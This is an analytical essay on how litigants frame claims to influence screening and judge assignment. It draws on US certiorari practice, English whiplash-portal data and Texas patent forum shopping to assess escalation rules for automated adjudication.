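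A conflict is related to novelty but easier to define. Both involve unsettled law, but a petitioner who alleges a conflict has to name two decisions that anyone can look up. The Supreme Court's Rule 10 narrows the claim further. As Mondaq's *Certiorari Practice* explains, the rule refers to conflicts on important matters of federal law between federal appeals courts, or with a state's highest court. It omits disagreements within a single appeals court or with trial courts, which ordinarily don't earn review.

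Petitioners are tempted to present two decisions that merely reached different results as if they had adopted different rules. Suppose that, under a federal law against misleading debt-collection letters, one appeals court ruled against a collector whose letter left out the date of the debt, and another ruled for a collector whose letter gave the date in a footnote. The debtor who lost the second case then petitions the Supreme Court, alleging a conflict over whether collectors must disclose the date.

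*Frequently Asked Questions*, Totaro's practical guide for petitioners, suggests testing a conflict that the lower court did not acknowledge by asking whether the case would have come out differently in the other court. Here it probably would not, because the first court objected to a missing date and the second letter had one. If the first court had required the date to appear in the main text, the debtor would have won there, and the conflict would be real. Software that compares wording would rate the two decisions as similar in either version of the example, because the versions differ by one sentence of the first court's reasoning.

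Lawyers call only the second version a "true" conflict. Justice Felix Frankfurter called it a "head-on collision" between two courts, according to an abstract held by NCJRS, a US government library on criminal justice. According to the same abstract, the petitioner must also show that the question is important and keeps coming up.

### How clerks and opponents check the claim

Seven of the nine justices share the first reading of petitions through the cert pool. According to SCOTUSblog, a law clerk in one of the seven chambers reviews each petition and typically writes a memo with an initial recommendation for all seven. Justices Alito and Gorsuch do not take part, so their chambers can provide a separate check. Palmer notes in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"* that the Court assigns petitions to the clerks at random, so a petitioner cannot write for a particular reader.

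A clerk can test an alleged conflict between decisions by reading them and asking whether their outcomes differ because of the law or the facts. The clerk can also check whether a later ruling has resolved the disagreement, and whether the question affects the result of the petitioner's case. An alleged conflict that fails any of these checks does not justify review, even if the petition quotes each decision accurately.

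The opponent may file a brief in opposition, which lawyers use to argue that the alleged conflict is illusory or that the lower courts need more time to work the question out. *Which Splits?* cites Arthur Hellman's finding that the Court is more likely to deny review when the respondent explains that an issue is not yet ripe. The Court's Rule 15 also requires the respondent's lawyers to point out any misstatement in the petition in this brief, "and not later". The respondent can waive the right to reply, and many do so to save money when a petition looks hopeless. If any justice shows interest, the Court can ask for a response, and by long practice it does not grant a petition without one.

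### How often is the alleged conflict real?

Political scientists who study petitions record alleged and actual conflicts separately, because a petitioner's claim is not enough to establish that a conflict exists. To measure reliably how often these claims are wrong, independent readers would have to compare the decisions cited in each of a random sample of petitions. The available figures measure something similar, but not this error rate.

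The legal scholar David Stras found that the cert pool clerks' recommendations differed from the Court's decisions in 1.46 percent of cases in the 1984 and 1985 terms and 0.86 percent in the 1991 and 1992 terms, according to the ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says*. *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, a study of clerks and petitions, also cites Stras for agreement above 98 percent.

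These agreement rates are weaker evidence of the clerks' skill than they seem. At today's grant rate of about 1 percent, a clerk who recommended denial every time, without reading anything, would agree with the Court 99 percent of the time. The grant rate was higher in the years Stras studied, but the same problem applies. Agreement between clerks and justices also can't show whether either was right about a conflict. The justices may have relied on the memo, and *Seasonal Affective Disorder* mentions other work which found that clerks' recommendations influence the Court under some conditions.

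The ABA Journal article also quotes Howard Bashman, an appellate lawyer who read some of the pool memos in what he called a "casual examination". He concluded that the Court denies the vast majority of petitions because they "fall far short" of its objective criteria, and that clerks examine the closer calls in much more depth. His reading suggests that clerks reject most petitions without much trouble, but he gives no count of false conflicts.

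The denial rate can't replace such a count, because the Court leaves many real conflicts unresolved, sometimes deliberately, so that more lower courts can consider the question first. *Which Splits?* describes research by Deborah Beim and Kelly Rader, who found that the Court usually resolves a split within three years or not at all, and favours splits that are growing and have spread beyond the first two courts. The Court was about 31 percent more likely to resolve splits over economic activity than those over criminal procedure. It may therefore turn down a prisoner who alleges a real conflict but hear a company that alleges a similar one.

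Critics of the pool worry more about missing worthy cases than about false claims. Palmer reports that Kenneth Starr, a former clerk and Solicitor General, complained that cases worthy of the justices' attention enter the pool and never come out. A single overworked clerk who has learned to distrust alleged conflicts may distrust a real one. An escalation rule based on suspicion of every novelty claim would likewise keep some honest litigants from reaching a human judge.

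### What changes when software does the sorting

All of these screeners except the German judges have a document that neither party wrote. The Board of Immigration Appeals has the immigration judge's decision, the federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court have the lower courts' judgments, and the Strasbourg court has the decisions of the national courts. Someone neutral has already found the facts and identified the issues, so a lawyer who misdescribes the case has to contradict a written record. An automated adjudicator at the start of a dispute has only the parties' accounts and their evidence. The American evidence therefore probably makes sorting look easier than it would be for a tenant's deposit claim.

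Legal knowledge also lets a screener recognise an old question in new words. A tenant might describe the landlord's app as an unprecedented problem of algorithmic valuation. A judge may recall that courts have long decided how much weight to give an estimate from an absent surveyor, and treat the app as a version of the same problem. A score based on text similarity doesn't make that connection, because few of the surveyor cases mention phones or software. A language model that reads the claim alongside the precedents might make it, but the claimant's wording could also mislead the model.

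The opponent's reply is the easiest check for software to copy, and the most likely to fail in the disputes that automated adjudicators would handle. Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2026) report in *Managerial Courts* that most American civil cases now set a party with a lawyer against one without. Debt collection and eviction cases make up much of that caseload. A debtor who does not know that a contract clause is untested cannot tell the software that the creditor has hidden this. The check works better against overstated novelty, where the opponent is often a repeat litigant with past cases to cite.

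Having people screen every claim would restore some of what is lost, but it would also use up much of the saving from automation. Some courts have found it cheaper to have trained staff read the file before a judge does. Engstrom and colleagues describe how the civil division in Miami-Dade County, Florida, hired case managers when annual foreclosure filings rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000. The case managers screened the files and attached a top sheet that flagged legal and evidentiary issues for the judge. They did not decide the cases, so the judge who read the sheet could still correct a mistake on it. In a two-tier system, the same mistake might keep the case from ever reaching a judge.

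A court task force in Miami-Dade also considered sending groups of cases brought by the same bank to a single judge, who could then monitor the bank's tactics. That would sort cases by who filed them, which is hard to disguise with wording. It would also expose the letting company's membership-fee clause, because a judge handling fifty of its claims would notice the same clause in every tenancy agreement.

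## What happened when England moved minor injury claims to an online portal?

Since 2021, England and Wales have sorted minor road-accident injury claims with an online form, whereas courts that sort cases by novelty have lawyers read the file. Claimants tick boxes that describe their injuries, and their answers affect the claim's value and whether it stays on the quick route. By the end of June 2026 they had submitted about 1.3 million claims, so the portal offers far more data on how people describe their own cases than any court does.

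### What changed in May 2021

Whiplash is a soft-tissue injury of the neck, back or shoulder, usually from a sudden jolt in a car. Until 2021, the two sides negotiated the compensation or a court set it, using past awards as a guide. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Post-implementation review of the Whiplash Reform Programme* (2025), the average award for a whiplash injury expected to last nine months was about 2,600 pounds. The government at the time thought there were too many of these claims and that they cost too much.

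On 31 May 2021 England brought in a fixed tariff for whiplash injuries expected to last up to two years. The sum depends on how long the injury lasts and whether the claimant also has a minor psychological injury, such as anxiety about driving. The first tariff ran from 240 pounds for an injury of up to three months to 4,345 pounds for one of 18 to 24 months with a psychological element. The award for an injury of six to nine months was 840 pounds, about a third of the old average. The amounts rose by roughly 15 percent for accidents on or after 31 May 2025.

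On the same day, the limit for treating a road injury as a small claim rose from 1,000 to 5,000 pounds. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs in claims above the limit, but a claimant below it who hires a lawyer generally has to pay the lawyer's fees, usually out of the compensation.

The third change was the portal itself, Official Injury Claim. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an insurance industry body, runs it for the ministry. It is free to use and takes claims worth up to 5,000 pounds for the injury and 10,000 pounds in total. The claimant or a lawyer fills in the form, and the insurer of the driver said to be at fault admits or denies liability. A medical expert then reports on the injuries, since the law forbids settling a whiplash claim without medical evidence. The insurer makes an offer and the two sides negotiate. If they cannot agree, the claimant can go to court. The software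 passes documents and offers between the two sides but does not make any decisions about the claim.

### What an extra injury is worth

The tariff covers only whiplash and minor psychological injuries. The older method still applies to other injuries, including bruises, cuts, fractures, headaches and sprains. Someone with a sore neck and a bruised knee therefore has what lawyers call a mixed claim, in which the tariff sets the compensation for the neck and the two sides argue over the amount for the knee.

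A knee injury, which falls outside the tariff, can easily be worth more than a neck injury covered by it. In Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026), which covers April to June 2026, the average settlement since launch included about 750 pounds under the tariff. Where the insurer also paid for non-tariff injuries, that payment averaged about 1,075 pounds. The figures are almost the same for claimants with and without lawyers.

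Under the tariff, a driver whose neck hurt for eight months after an accident in 2022 gets 840 pounds, or 895 if she also has minor anxiety. She can ask for up to 20 percent more, or 168 pounds on the basic sum, on the ground that her injury or circumstances were exceptional. But if she also bruised her knee, and that injury would bring her 1,000 pounds by itself, her compensation could more than double.

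For nearly three years, it was unclear how much of that 1,000 pounds she should get. The driver's neck and knee injuries each kept her from sleeping and playing tennis, so awarding the full sum for both pays her twice for the same suffering. Insurers argued that payment for the knee should cover only the suffering that the neck had not already caused, while claimants' lawyers wanted to add the two sums together. The first such claims reached the portal in the summer of 2021, and Legal Futures' *More than 90% of OIC claims brought by lawyers* reported a plan to rush test cases to the Court of Appeal, with no timetable. In November 2022, the law firm DWF still expected the Court of Appeal to hear the arguments within weeks (*Strategic update*, 2022).

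In March 2024, the UK Supreme Court settled how to value claims that combine tariff and other injuries in *Hassam v Rabot*. The judge finds the tariff sum, values the other injuries separately, and adds the two. If the total pays twice for the same suffering, the judge reduces it, but not below the value of the other injuries alone. In Mr Rabot's case, the tariff sum was £1,390 and his knee injuries were worth £2,500. The trial judge cut the total of £3,890 to £3,100, and that award stood.

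The overlap rule reduces the gain from listing another injury, but usually by less than half. Mr Rabot's knee injuries still added 1,710 pounds to what he would have received for whiplash alone.

### How often claimants ask for more

Claimants submitted 56,812 claims between April and June 2026. Of the 54,591 that had an injury type on record, only 26.5 percent fell entirely under the whiplash tariff. Another 69.5 percent combined tariff and non-tariff injuries, and almost all the rest involved no whiplash.

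Claimants asked for an exceptional uplift in 14,477 claims, or 25.5 percent of the total. Those without lawyers asked for one in 38.4 percent of their claims, compared with 23.6 percent for those with lawyers. Insurers have paid an uplift in only 7,667 of the 463,254 settlements completed since the launch, or 1.7 percent.

The two percentages describe different groups of claims. The requests come from a single quarter and the settlements from five years, and the average claim takes about a year to settle, so hardly any of those 14,477 requests can be among the settlements. Claimants who hold out for the uplift may also end up in court, and the settlement figures don't count claims that do. An insurer may instead raise its total offer without calling any of it an uplift.

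The proportion of claimants who ask for an uplift has hardly changed since 2021, so a rough comparison is reasonable. If settled claimants asked as often as the people who claimed in spring 2026, about one request in fifteen succeeded. The average uplift is about 160 pounds, so a request is worth about 10 pounds on average. By the payoff formula for misdescribing a case, a request is worth making whenever it costs the claimant less than that. The form is free, and ticking the box takes a minute or two.

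Claimants without lawyers seem to make more of these requests and do better with them. An uplift appears in 4.5 percent of their tariff settlements, against 1.3 percent for claimants with lawyers. Even if lawyers pick stronger cases, their rate may be lower because the strongest go to court instead. Of the claims that left the portal unsettled in the quarter, 21 percent of those with lawyers went to court, against 6 percent of those without. The published figures can't confirm this explanation.

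Most people who ask for an uplift may be honest. The portal describes exceptional circumstances as the accident's effects on someone's home, work, social life or activities, and almost any injury affects at least one of these. Of the 2,761 claimants without lawyers who asked for an uplift, 2,021 cited both injury and circumstances as grounds. Fewer than half of lawyers' requests cited both. Someone injured for the first time may well find the experience exceptional, whereas a lawyer has seen hundreds of similar injuries.

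Extra injuries show a similar gap between claims and payments. In spring 2026, 73 percent of claims with a recorded type listed an injury outside the tariff, but only 41 percent of settlements since launch included a payment for one. The same warnings apply, and lawyers also had good reason to settle simple claims first while the courts were deciding how to value mixed ones. The medical report may also fail to confirm the knee injury, and a novelty claim would not automatically face that kind of independent check.

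### How the mix changed over time

The trend starts with Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2021), which covers the first three months. The uplift figures for that period come from Legal Futures. The other rows use the quarterly releases for April to June 2025 and for each quarter from October 2025 to June 2026.

| Period | Tariff only | Mixed | Asked for uplift, no lawyer | Asked for uplift, with lawyer |
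|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2021 | 33% | 61% | 40% | 24% |
| April–June 2025 | 27.2% | 69.3% | 40.0% | 23.6% |
| October–December 2025 | 27.0% | 69.2% | 39.7% | 24.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 27.4% | 68.7% | 38.7% | 25.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 26.5% | 69.5% | 38.4% | 23.6% |

The 2021 row is not quite comparable with the others, because its percentages appear to count every claim, including those with no injury type yet. Weightmans' *Official Injury Claim quarterly data releases*, another law firm's commentary, puts the tariff-only share for the same three months at 34.5 percent, probably because it left those claims out. By spring 2026, the share had fallen eight points from that figure, or about six and a half from the 33 percent in the table.

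Weightmans put the share at 29.2 percent by July to September 2022, so about two thirds of the eight-point fall came in the first sixteen months. Lawyers may have learned most of what they needed to know about presenting claims under the new rules in that time, but a change in who claimed would also fit the pattern. Claimants listed additional injuries more often, while requests for an uplift stayed at the same level. Listing another injury can bring in 1,000 pounds, and requesting an uplift about 10.

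The 2021 release can't show the mix of claims before the tariff, because the portal opened on the day the tariff began. Even in the first three months, 61 percent of claims were mixed. If lawyers had already changed how they described injuries by then, the first row of the table includes that change.

### Leaving the portal

In spring 2026, more claims left the portal without a settlement (27,486) than settled (24,961). Claimants withdrew about half of the claims that left without settling and took about a fifth to court. Insurers removed most of the rest, which they can do for reasons including complex issues of fact or law, an injury worth more than 5,000 pounds, a formal allegation of fraud and a dispute over what caused the injury. Official Injury Claim had asked firms to clear out claims that nobody was pursuing, which inflates the number of withdrawals and removals.

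The removal of complex cases is the part of the portal most like an escalation rule, since it depends on what the case is about. Official Injury Claim publishes charts of the reasons people give for withdrawals and removals. The charts appear to show "complex issues of law" at 27 percent for claims with a lawyer and 39 percent for claims without. Neither percentage changes across the four releases from 2025 and 2026 in the table, so the charts probably cover everything since the launch.

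Those are high figures for claims about sore necks and bruises, especially as insurers admit at least partial liability in 79 percent of the claims they decide on. But claimants and professional users choose the reason themselves, and Official Injury Claim warns that the categories are only an approximate guide. Some will have chosen complexity because nothing else fitted, and others may have meant that the injury was complicated. Until March 2024, most claims also raised an unsettled legal question about how to value two kinds of injury together. The charts have no quarterly breakdown, which could show whether people chose the label less often after the Supreme Court's ruling.

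It is also unclear who benefits when a claim leaves the portal. A claimant's lawyer has a reason to want a case valued above 5,000 pounds, since the other side may then have to pay the legal costs. An insurer may want a difficult claim removed because the claimant could then give up. Insurers removed 952 of the 1,465 claims without a lawyer that left in the quarter. Because insurers deal with many claims, they are much better placed than claimants to know what removal will do.

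### Are the extra injuries real?

Insurers and their advisers think the tariff has encouraged people to add injuries. Insurance Times' *OIC portal savings ‘at risk’ as non-tariff personal injury claims surge* reported a data analytics firm's warning that non-tariff injuries made up more than half of submissions and could erode the savings from the reform. But by the portal's own count, mixed claims were over half from the start, so "surge" overstates what happened.

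Verisk, a company whose software values injury claims, found that the share of settlements in which the medical report mentioned psychological injury rose by 19.1 percent between late 2021 and late 2025, across this portal and the older one for larger claims. Verisk suggests several causes, including the tariff, greater awareness of mental health and the ministry's broad definition of a minor psychological injury. Its comparison begins after the reform, and the company sells its services to insurers.

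The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents claimants' lawyers, rejects the insurers' argument. In Legal Futures' *Whiplash reforms have “utterly failed”, government told*, it points out that the number of claims with a non-tariff element fell by 7 percent between 2022 and 2024. But the insurers' argument is about the share of claims with such an element, and motor injury claims of every kind have been falling. Solicitors Journal's *Personal injury claims numbers plummet dramatically* reports a drop of 14 percent in 2025 alone and 58 percent since 2018. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mixed claims in the portal fell by 5 percent and tariff-only claims by 8 percent, so the share of mixed claims rose slightly even though their number fell.

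The falling total also suggests an explanation without exaggeration. Suppose that 33 of every 100 claimants in 2021 had tariff-only claims, and that ten of those 33 later decided that a few hundred pounds was not worth the trouble. Then 23 of the remaining 90 would have tariff-only claims, or 25.6 percent. This is close to the share in spring 2026, although nobody has added an injury.

Claimants may also be listing real injuries that earlier claimants left out. Before 2021, someone with a bad neck and a bruised knee could negotiate one sum for everything and had little reason to itemise the knee. Now the tariff fixes the payment for the neck, so an honest claimant has to list the knee to be paid for it. If so, claims have become more accurate, and the tariff has saved less than expected because it covers only one of the injuries people suffer.

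The Association's better argument concerns the 5,000-pound limit. If lawyers were inflating claims to get past it, more claims should be reaching the older portal, which handles injuries worth between 5,000 and 25,000 pounds. But the Association expected 2025 to set a record low there. The overall fall in claims explains some of that, but a large movement across the limit would probably still have been visible. So claimants may be listing extra injuries to get more money within the newer portal, but there is little sign that many are doing so to leave it.

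The Ministry of Justice has described the tariff as a way to reset damages to a level "proportionate to the pain and suffering endured". Its 2024 statutory review kept the structure and raised the sums for inflation. The wider review that opened in October 2025 covered, among other things, whether the legal definition of whiplash captures all the relevant claims. A broader definition would put more of the added injuries under the tariff. Insurers have asked for the tariff to cover other injuries and for a higher small-claims limit, and the Association opposes both.

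That review has no known published result. In a ministerial statement, *Whiplash Reform Programme* (2025), the Ministry of Justice promised a report in spring 2026. By April the target was the summer, according to the minutes of the ministry's *Official Injury Claim (OIC) Advisory Group meeting* (2026). In late July the ministry's consultation page, *Whiplash reforms post-implementation review* (2025), still listed no outcome.

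The same minutes record a discussion of what counts as a "minor" psychological injury. A minor one falls under the tariff and adds little, while a more serious one is valued separately. Some members of the group, which includes insurers' and claimants' lawyers, worried that medical experts might not feel confident enough to call an injury only minor. The group also discussed a rule about offers. Once the insurer offers the tariff sum for whiplash with minor psychological injury, the claimant cannot counter-offer on the whiplash-only tariff, presumably to seek a separate payment for the psychological injury. With a boundary this vague, disputes over the label continue after the form is complete, and the medical expert's choice of word can matter as much as the claimant's.

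### From tick-boxes to escalation

The uplift data give some idea of how many people would tick a box marked "my case raises a new question" if an escalation rule included one. If an automated adjudicator received 10,000 claims, 170 of them novel, and all 170 of those litigants ticked the box, a total matching the rate of uplift requests would send 2,550 claims to a judge. The judge would see 14 routine cases for every novel one, and the software would save much less of the court's time than its designers expected.

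The comparison is loose because claimants get money from an uplift but a human judge from escalation. A judge can be worth more than 10 pounds to a claimant who expects to do better there, so more people might tick the box. But escalation also means delay, and someone who wants 900 pounds back quickly may not tick it. An insurer can also refuse to pay an uplift and keep negotiating, so an unfounded request does little harm. Under a rule that escalated every ticked case, an unfounded request would succeed before anyone had examined it.

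The history of mixed claims also shows a problem with using novelty to decide which claims go to a judge, even when nobody exaggerates. In the portal's first three months, 27,954 claims raised the question that *Hassam v Rabot* later answered. All of them were therefore novel, and a strict rule would have sent every one to a judge, although the courts needed only a pair of test cases to decide the method. The other claimants had to wait for the answer or settle without it, and Weightmans described the effect in late 2022 as "more friction, uncertainty and delay".

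## What happens when the court or judge depends on what the claimant files?

In the injury portal, a claimant's answers mostly affect what the claim is worth. In many courts, what a claimant files also determines who decides the case. Sometimes the claimant picks the courthouse and so the judge, and sometimes the wording of the claim determines which court has the power to hear it. Lawyers in the United States have used both kinds of rule for forum shopping for decades, with large sums at stake. Forum shopping means choosing a court or judge that one expects to favour one's side.

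### How one judge came to hear a quarter of American patent cases

Federal patent law is the same across the United States, and one appeals court, the Federal Circuit, hears the appeals. A patent owner who prefers one trial court to another is therefore choosing it for its judges, juries, speed or procedure. Until 2017, a patent owner could sue a company almost anywhere the company sold the disputed product.

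The Eastern District of Texas, a largely rural area, became the favourite court of patent plaintiffs. According to the law firm Nutter's *Forum Shopping in the Eastern District of Texas*, it ranked first for patent filings in 2008 but fell to fifth in 2009, as defendants asked far more often for transfers to other districts. Plaintiffs then gave their cases local links by incorporating or opening an office in the district, choosing experts who lived there, or adding a small local business as an extra defendant. The district recovered, and a review on the legal website Jotwell later put its share of recent patent suits at about 28 percent. In 2015 the share passed 40 percent. Part of the rise came from a 2011 law that made patent owners file separate cases against unrelated defendants, which raised case counts most in districts where they had been suing many companies at once.

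Plaintiffs could often choose the judge as well as the district. IPWatchdog's *RPX says NPE patent litigation increased in 2015* (2016) quotes a critic who complained that every patent case filed in the town of Marshall went to the same judge, Rodney Gilstrap.

In May 2017 the Supreme Court narrowed patent owners' choice of court in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*. They can now sue an American company only in the state where it is incorporated, or in a district where it has a regular place of business and has allegedly infringed the patent. By 2020 the Eastern District's share had fallen to about 10 percent, according to Patent Progress (2020), an industry advocacy blog. The ruling also let defendants change where they could be sued by moving their places of business. In 2019 Apple closed its two shops in the district and opened one just outside it, a move that many commentators attributed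 to patent suits.

Patent suits then shifted to the Western District of Texas. The district includes Austin, where many technology companies have offices, and the venue rule applies to the district as a whole. A company with an office in Austin could therefore be sued in Waco, a smaller city 100 miles away with a single federal judge. That judge, Alan Albright, was a former patent litigator who took the bench in September 2018. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), he immediately issued an order on patent procedure and made it known that he wanted these cases. The Western District's share of national patent filings rose from 3 percent in 2018 to 24 percent in 2021, and Albright alone handled 23 percent. Patent Progress cites a finding that companies that own patents without making products filed more than 85 percent of the cases in the district.

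### Why a judge might want more cases

The legal scholars Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* that plaintiffs aren't solely responsible for this kind of growth. Some judges want more cases, whether for prestige, to help the local economy or, in elected courts, to win re-election. Since the plaintiff chooses the court, these judges have a reason to tilt the rules towards plaintiffs. Even if most judges don't want more cases, the few who do will attract a disproportionate share of them. Klerman and Reilly point to how judges in the Eastern District of Texas handled case management, the exchange of evidence and requests for transfer, among other things, and to state courts that attracted large class actions.

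The argument is weakest on motive. American federal judges have life tenure and a fixed salary, so more patent cases bring them only more work. In *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) model what judges gain from attracting cases. The patent figures fit the theory, but we can't tell from them whether a judge is bending the rules to attract plaintiffs or sincerely prefers fast trials, which plaintiffs also like.

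A private provider of automated adjudication earns a fee for each case, so it has a motive to favor whoever chooses the provider. If lenders or landlords name it in their standard contracts, it has a reason to please them. This is an inference from how courts behave, and a respondent's right to refuse, as in the American Arbitration Association's rules, would weaken the effect.

### Did random assignment work in Waco?

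On 25 July 2022 the chief judge of the Western District ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random to one of 12 judges, including Albright. Bloomberg Government's *West Texas Spreads Patent Case Duties, Curbing Judge Albright* (2022) explains that any case filed in Waco had previously gone to him automatically. The order cut the chance of getting him from certainty to about 8 percent. Patent law and the district's borders stayed the same, so the change comes close to an experiment on whether plaintiffs had been filing in Waco to get him.

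The early results were too few to mean much. Lex Machina's *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance* found that three judges received the district's first four patent cases after the order. Alia Moses received two, her first in nearly 20 years on the bench, and Albright received one. Even if all four were filed in Waco, a random draw among 12 judges would give Albright at least one 29 percent of the time.

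Over the following year, filings in the Western District fell. In 2023 the Eastern District was again the busiest patent court in the country, and in 2024 it received about a quarter of the patent cases filed nationally. We would expect this pattern if plaintiffs had filed in Waco because of the judge.

Other changes around the same time could also have affected where plaintiffs filed. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Western District of Texas Finally Spurred to Action* (2022) describes the order as a likely response to a November 2021 letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee and to Federal Circuit rulings that told Albright to transfer several cases elsewhere. Either the letter or the rulings could have discouraged plaintiffs without the order. But the Federal Circuit was already issuing those rulings in 2021, when the district's share peaked at 24 percent, so they had not stopped the growth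 by then. The letter is harder to rule out because it came only eight months before the order. By contrast, a change in Delaware, the other popular patent court, gave some plaintiffs a new reason to prefer Texas. In April 2022 its chief judge began requiring more disclosure of who owned and funded the parties.

The order also changed more than which judge heard a case. A case filed in Waco could now go to El Paso, hundreds of miles away, with different jurors and different procedures. The fall in filings therefore shows that plaintiffs valued something about litigating in Waco, most probably Albright's way of running cases, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to him.

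The order also did not apply to patent cases filed in the district's other divisions, as the law firm Akin Gump's *New Patent Cases Filed in Waco Will Be Randomly Assigned* (2022) points out. It did not affect pending cases either, and according to Winston & Strawn's *New Policy Impacts Patent Case Assignments Filed in Waco* (2022), Albright had 866 of the district's 906. Courts commonly give related cases to the same judge, so a plaintiff with an open case in Waco had a reason to describe the next one as related to it.

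The larger gap was that patent owners who could sue in the Eastern District went back to Marshall, 200 miles to the east, where they could again predict the judge. These included owners suing foreign companies, which *TC Heartland* does not protect. Random assignment seems to have worked in the court that adopted it, but much of the demand moved to a court without it. Likewise, if an escalation rule assigned judges at random in only one category of case, claimants might learn to describe their disputes as belonging to another.

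### Single-judge divisions

Waco is one of many federal court divisions with only one judge. Patently-O's *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”* (2024) notes that Republican state attorneys general have used such divisions in Texas to challenge federal policies on abortion, guns and immigration. The best-known case brought by private plaintiffs is from Amarillo, where Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk heard almost every civil suit. A group of doctors opposed to abortion incorporated there in August 2022 and sued in November to overturn the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. Kacsmaryk suspended the approval in April 2023. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the doctors had no standing to sue.

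By then the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, had issued a new policy on assigning cases. US Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) announced on 12 March that suits seeking to block or compel state or federal action would go to a judge drawn from the whole district. Van Tatenhove's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (2024), sent to judges three days later, used softer wording, saying that district courts "should" do this for suits over the statewide enforcement of state law, among others. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* offered several ways to comply. A court could draw judges from the whole district for all cases or for certain types, or have the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to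 Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024) reported criticism that the policy seemed aimed at political cases.

Federal law lets each court divide its cases by its own rules, so the guidance was only advisory. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, had perhaps the most reason to change its assignment process, but at the end of March 2024 its chief judge told Senator Chuck Schumer that its judges had decided not to do so for the time being. Congress did not pass any of the rival bills on the subject.

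Even full compliance would have had limits, because a random draw protects the other side only if the judges in the pool differ. Democratic attorneys general challenging the Trump administration in 2025 often sued in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, where a random draw changes little because Democratic presidents had appointed nearly all the active judges. The Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling in *Trump v. CASA* may have mattered more. It held that federal judges generally cannot block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. Class actions and some other routes remain open, but claimants now gain less from getting a single friendly judge.

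Forum shopping also harms litigants who take no part in it. *Forum Crowding*, an empirical study in the California Law Review, examines courts whose caseloads have grown because of forum shopping, and the effects on others who use those courts, such as civil rights plaintiffs and criminal defendants. An escalation rule that sent many routine cases to human judges would similarly affect honest litigants with novel cases, who would wait in the same queue.

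### What happens when a party can draw again

In April 2022 two teams of lawyers challenged an Alabama law that made it a crime to give transgender minors puberty blockers or hormones. The first team filed *Ladinsky* in the northern federal district. The second filed *Walker* in the middle district and marked it as related to an earlier lawsuit before Judge Myron Thompson. The attempt to bring the case before Thompson failed, and *Walker* ended up in the northern district, where a random draw assigned it to Judge Liles Burke. On the afternoon of 15 April another judge transferred *Ladinsky* to Burke as well.

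Less than two hours later, both teams had dropped their cases. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff do this without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. The *Walker* team gave up, but the *Ladinsky* team found new plaintiffs and sued again four days later, this time in the middle district. The new case went to Burke anyway.

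Three judges investigated, and Burke then decided on the penalties. In *Boe v. Marshall* (US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025), he found that two of the lawyers, Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss, had tried in bad faith to manipulate the random assignment of cases. He reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. He also fined a third lawyer, Carl Charles, $5,000 for misleading the investigating judges about a phone call to Thompson's chambers.

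The lawyers gave other reasons. They testified that the transfer had looked irregular, that they feared Burke had sought out the case, and that filing in another district was a way to get a judge properly assigned at random. They also admitted discussing the judges, and one recalled leaving a call with the impression that the chances before Burke were "slim to none". The lawyers had risked their careers to avoid Burke, but he ruled for their clients and blocked the part of the law that banned the drugs.

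Burke accepts forum shopping as lawful before a case has a judge, but distinguishes it from judge shopping after the draw. The judge who punished the lawyers was the one they had tried to avoid, which is awkward, though the three investigating judges had already found misconduct. The law is also unsettled. Seven law professors argue that federal law does not forbid the practice (Arnold, 2025, *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions*). Eagan and Doss told the appeals court in January 2026 that the sanctions amounted to an attempt to rewrite the rules (Law360, *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*). In June 2026, a judge dismissed a criminal case against Charles in a sealed order (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order*). That case was about his testimony on the phone call, not judge shopping itself,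 as Law Dork explained.

Some earlier attempts were cruder. Burke cites a lawyer who filed 13 near-identical suits and dropped all but one to choose his judge, and another who filed six and dropped five. Suppose that a quarter of a court's judges would favour the plaintiff and that each draw is independent. The chance of at least one favourable judge in *n* draws is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

which is 25 percent for one suit, 82 percent for six and 98 percent for 13. At today's federal filing fee of 405 dollars, the 13 suits would cost 5,265 dollars. Someone who can see the result of a draw and discard it has not really accepted a random judge.

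Rule 41 limits repeated refiling by treating a plaintiff's second voluntary dismissal of the same claim as a defeat on the merits. In May 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, applied this rule to an insurer that wanted to avoid paying for a boat fire. Ferguson (2026), in *11th Circ. Says Two-Dismissal Rule Sinks Boat Insurer's Claim*, reports that the insurer could not sue a third time even though both sides had agreed to the first dismissal. In the example above, two draws would give the plaintiff a 44 percent chance of a favourable judge, which is higher than 25 percent but far below 98 percent.

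The limit applies to a particular plaintiff and claim, so it does little against a party that can find new plaintiffs, as the *Ladinsky* team did. It does even less against a company with a thousand similar claims, which can drop those assigned to an unfavorable judge and pursue the rest. Under an escalation rule, a claimant might withdraw a claim that the software had not sent to a judge, reword it in a few minutes with an AI drafting tool and submit it again. Random audits of automated decisions would have the same weakness if a party could withdraw after learning that its case had been picked.

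### Promising to ask for less

A claimant can also influence who decides by changing what the claim asks for. In the United States, a defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court, a step called removal, if the federal court could have heard it from the start. Many companies prefer federal courts for class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. In 2005 Congress helped them by giving federal courts power over most class actions worth more than $5 million in total.

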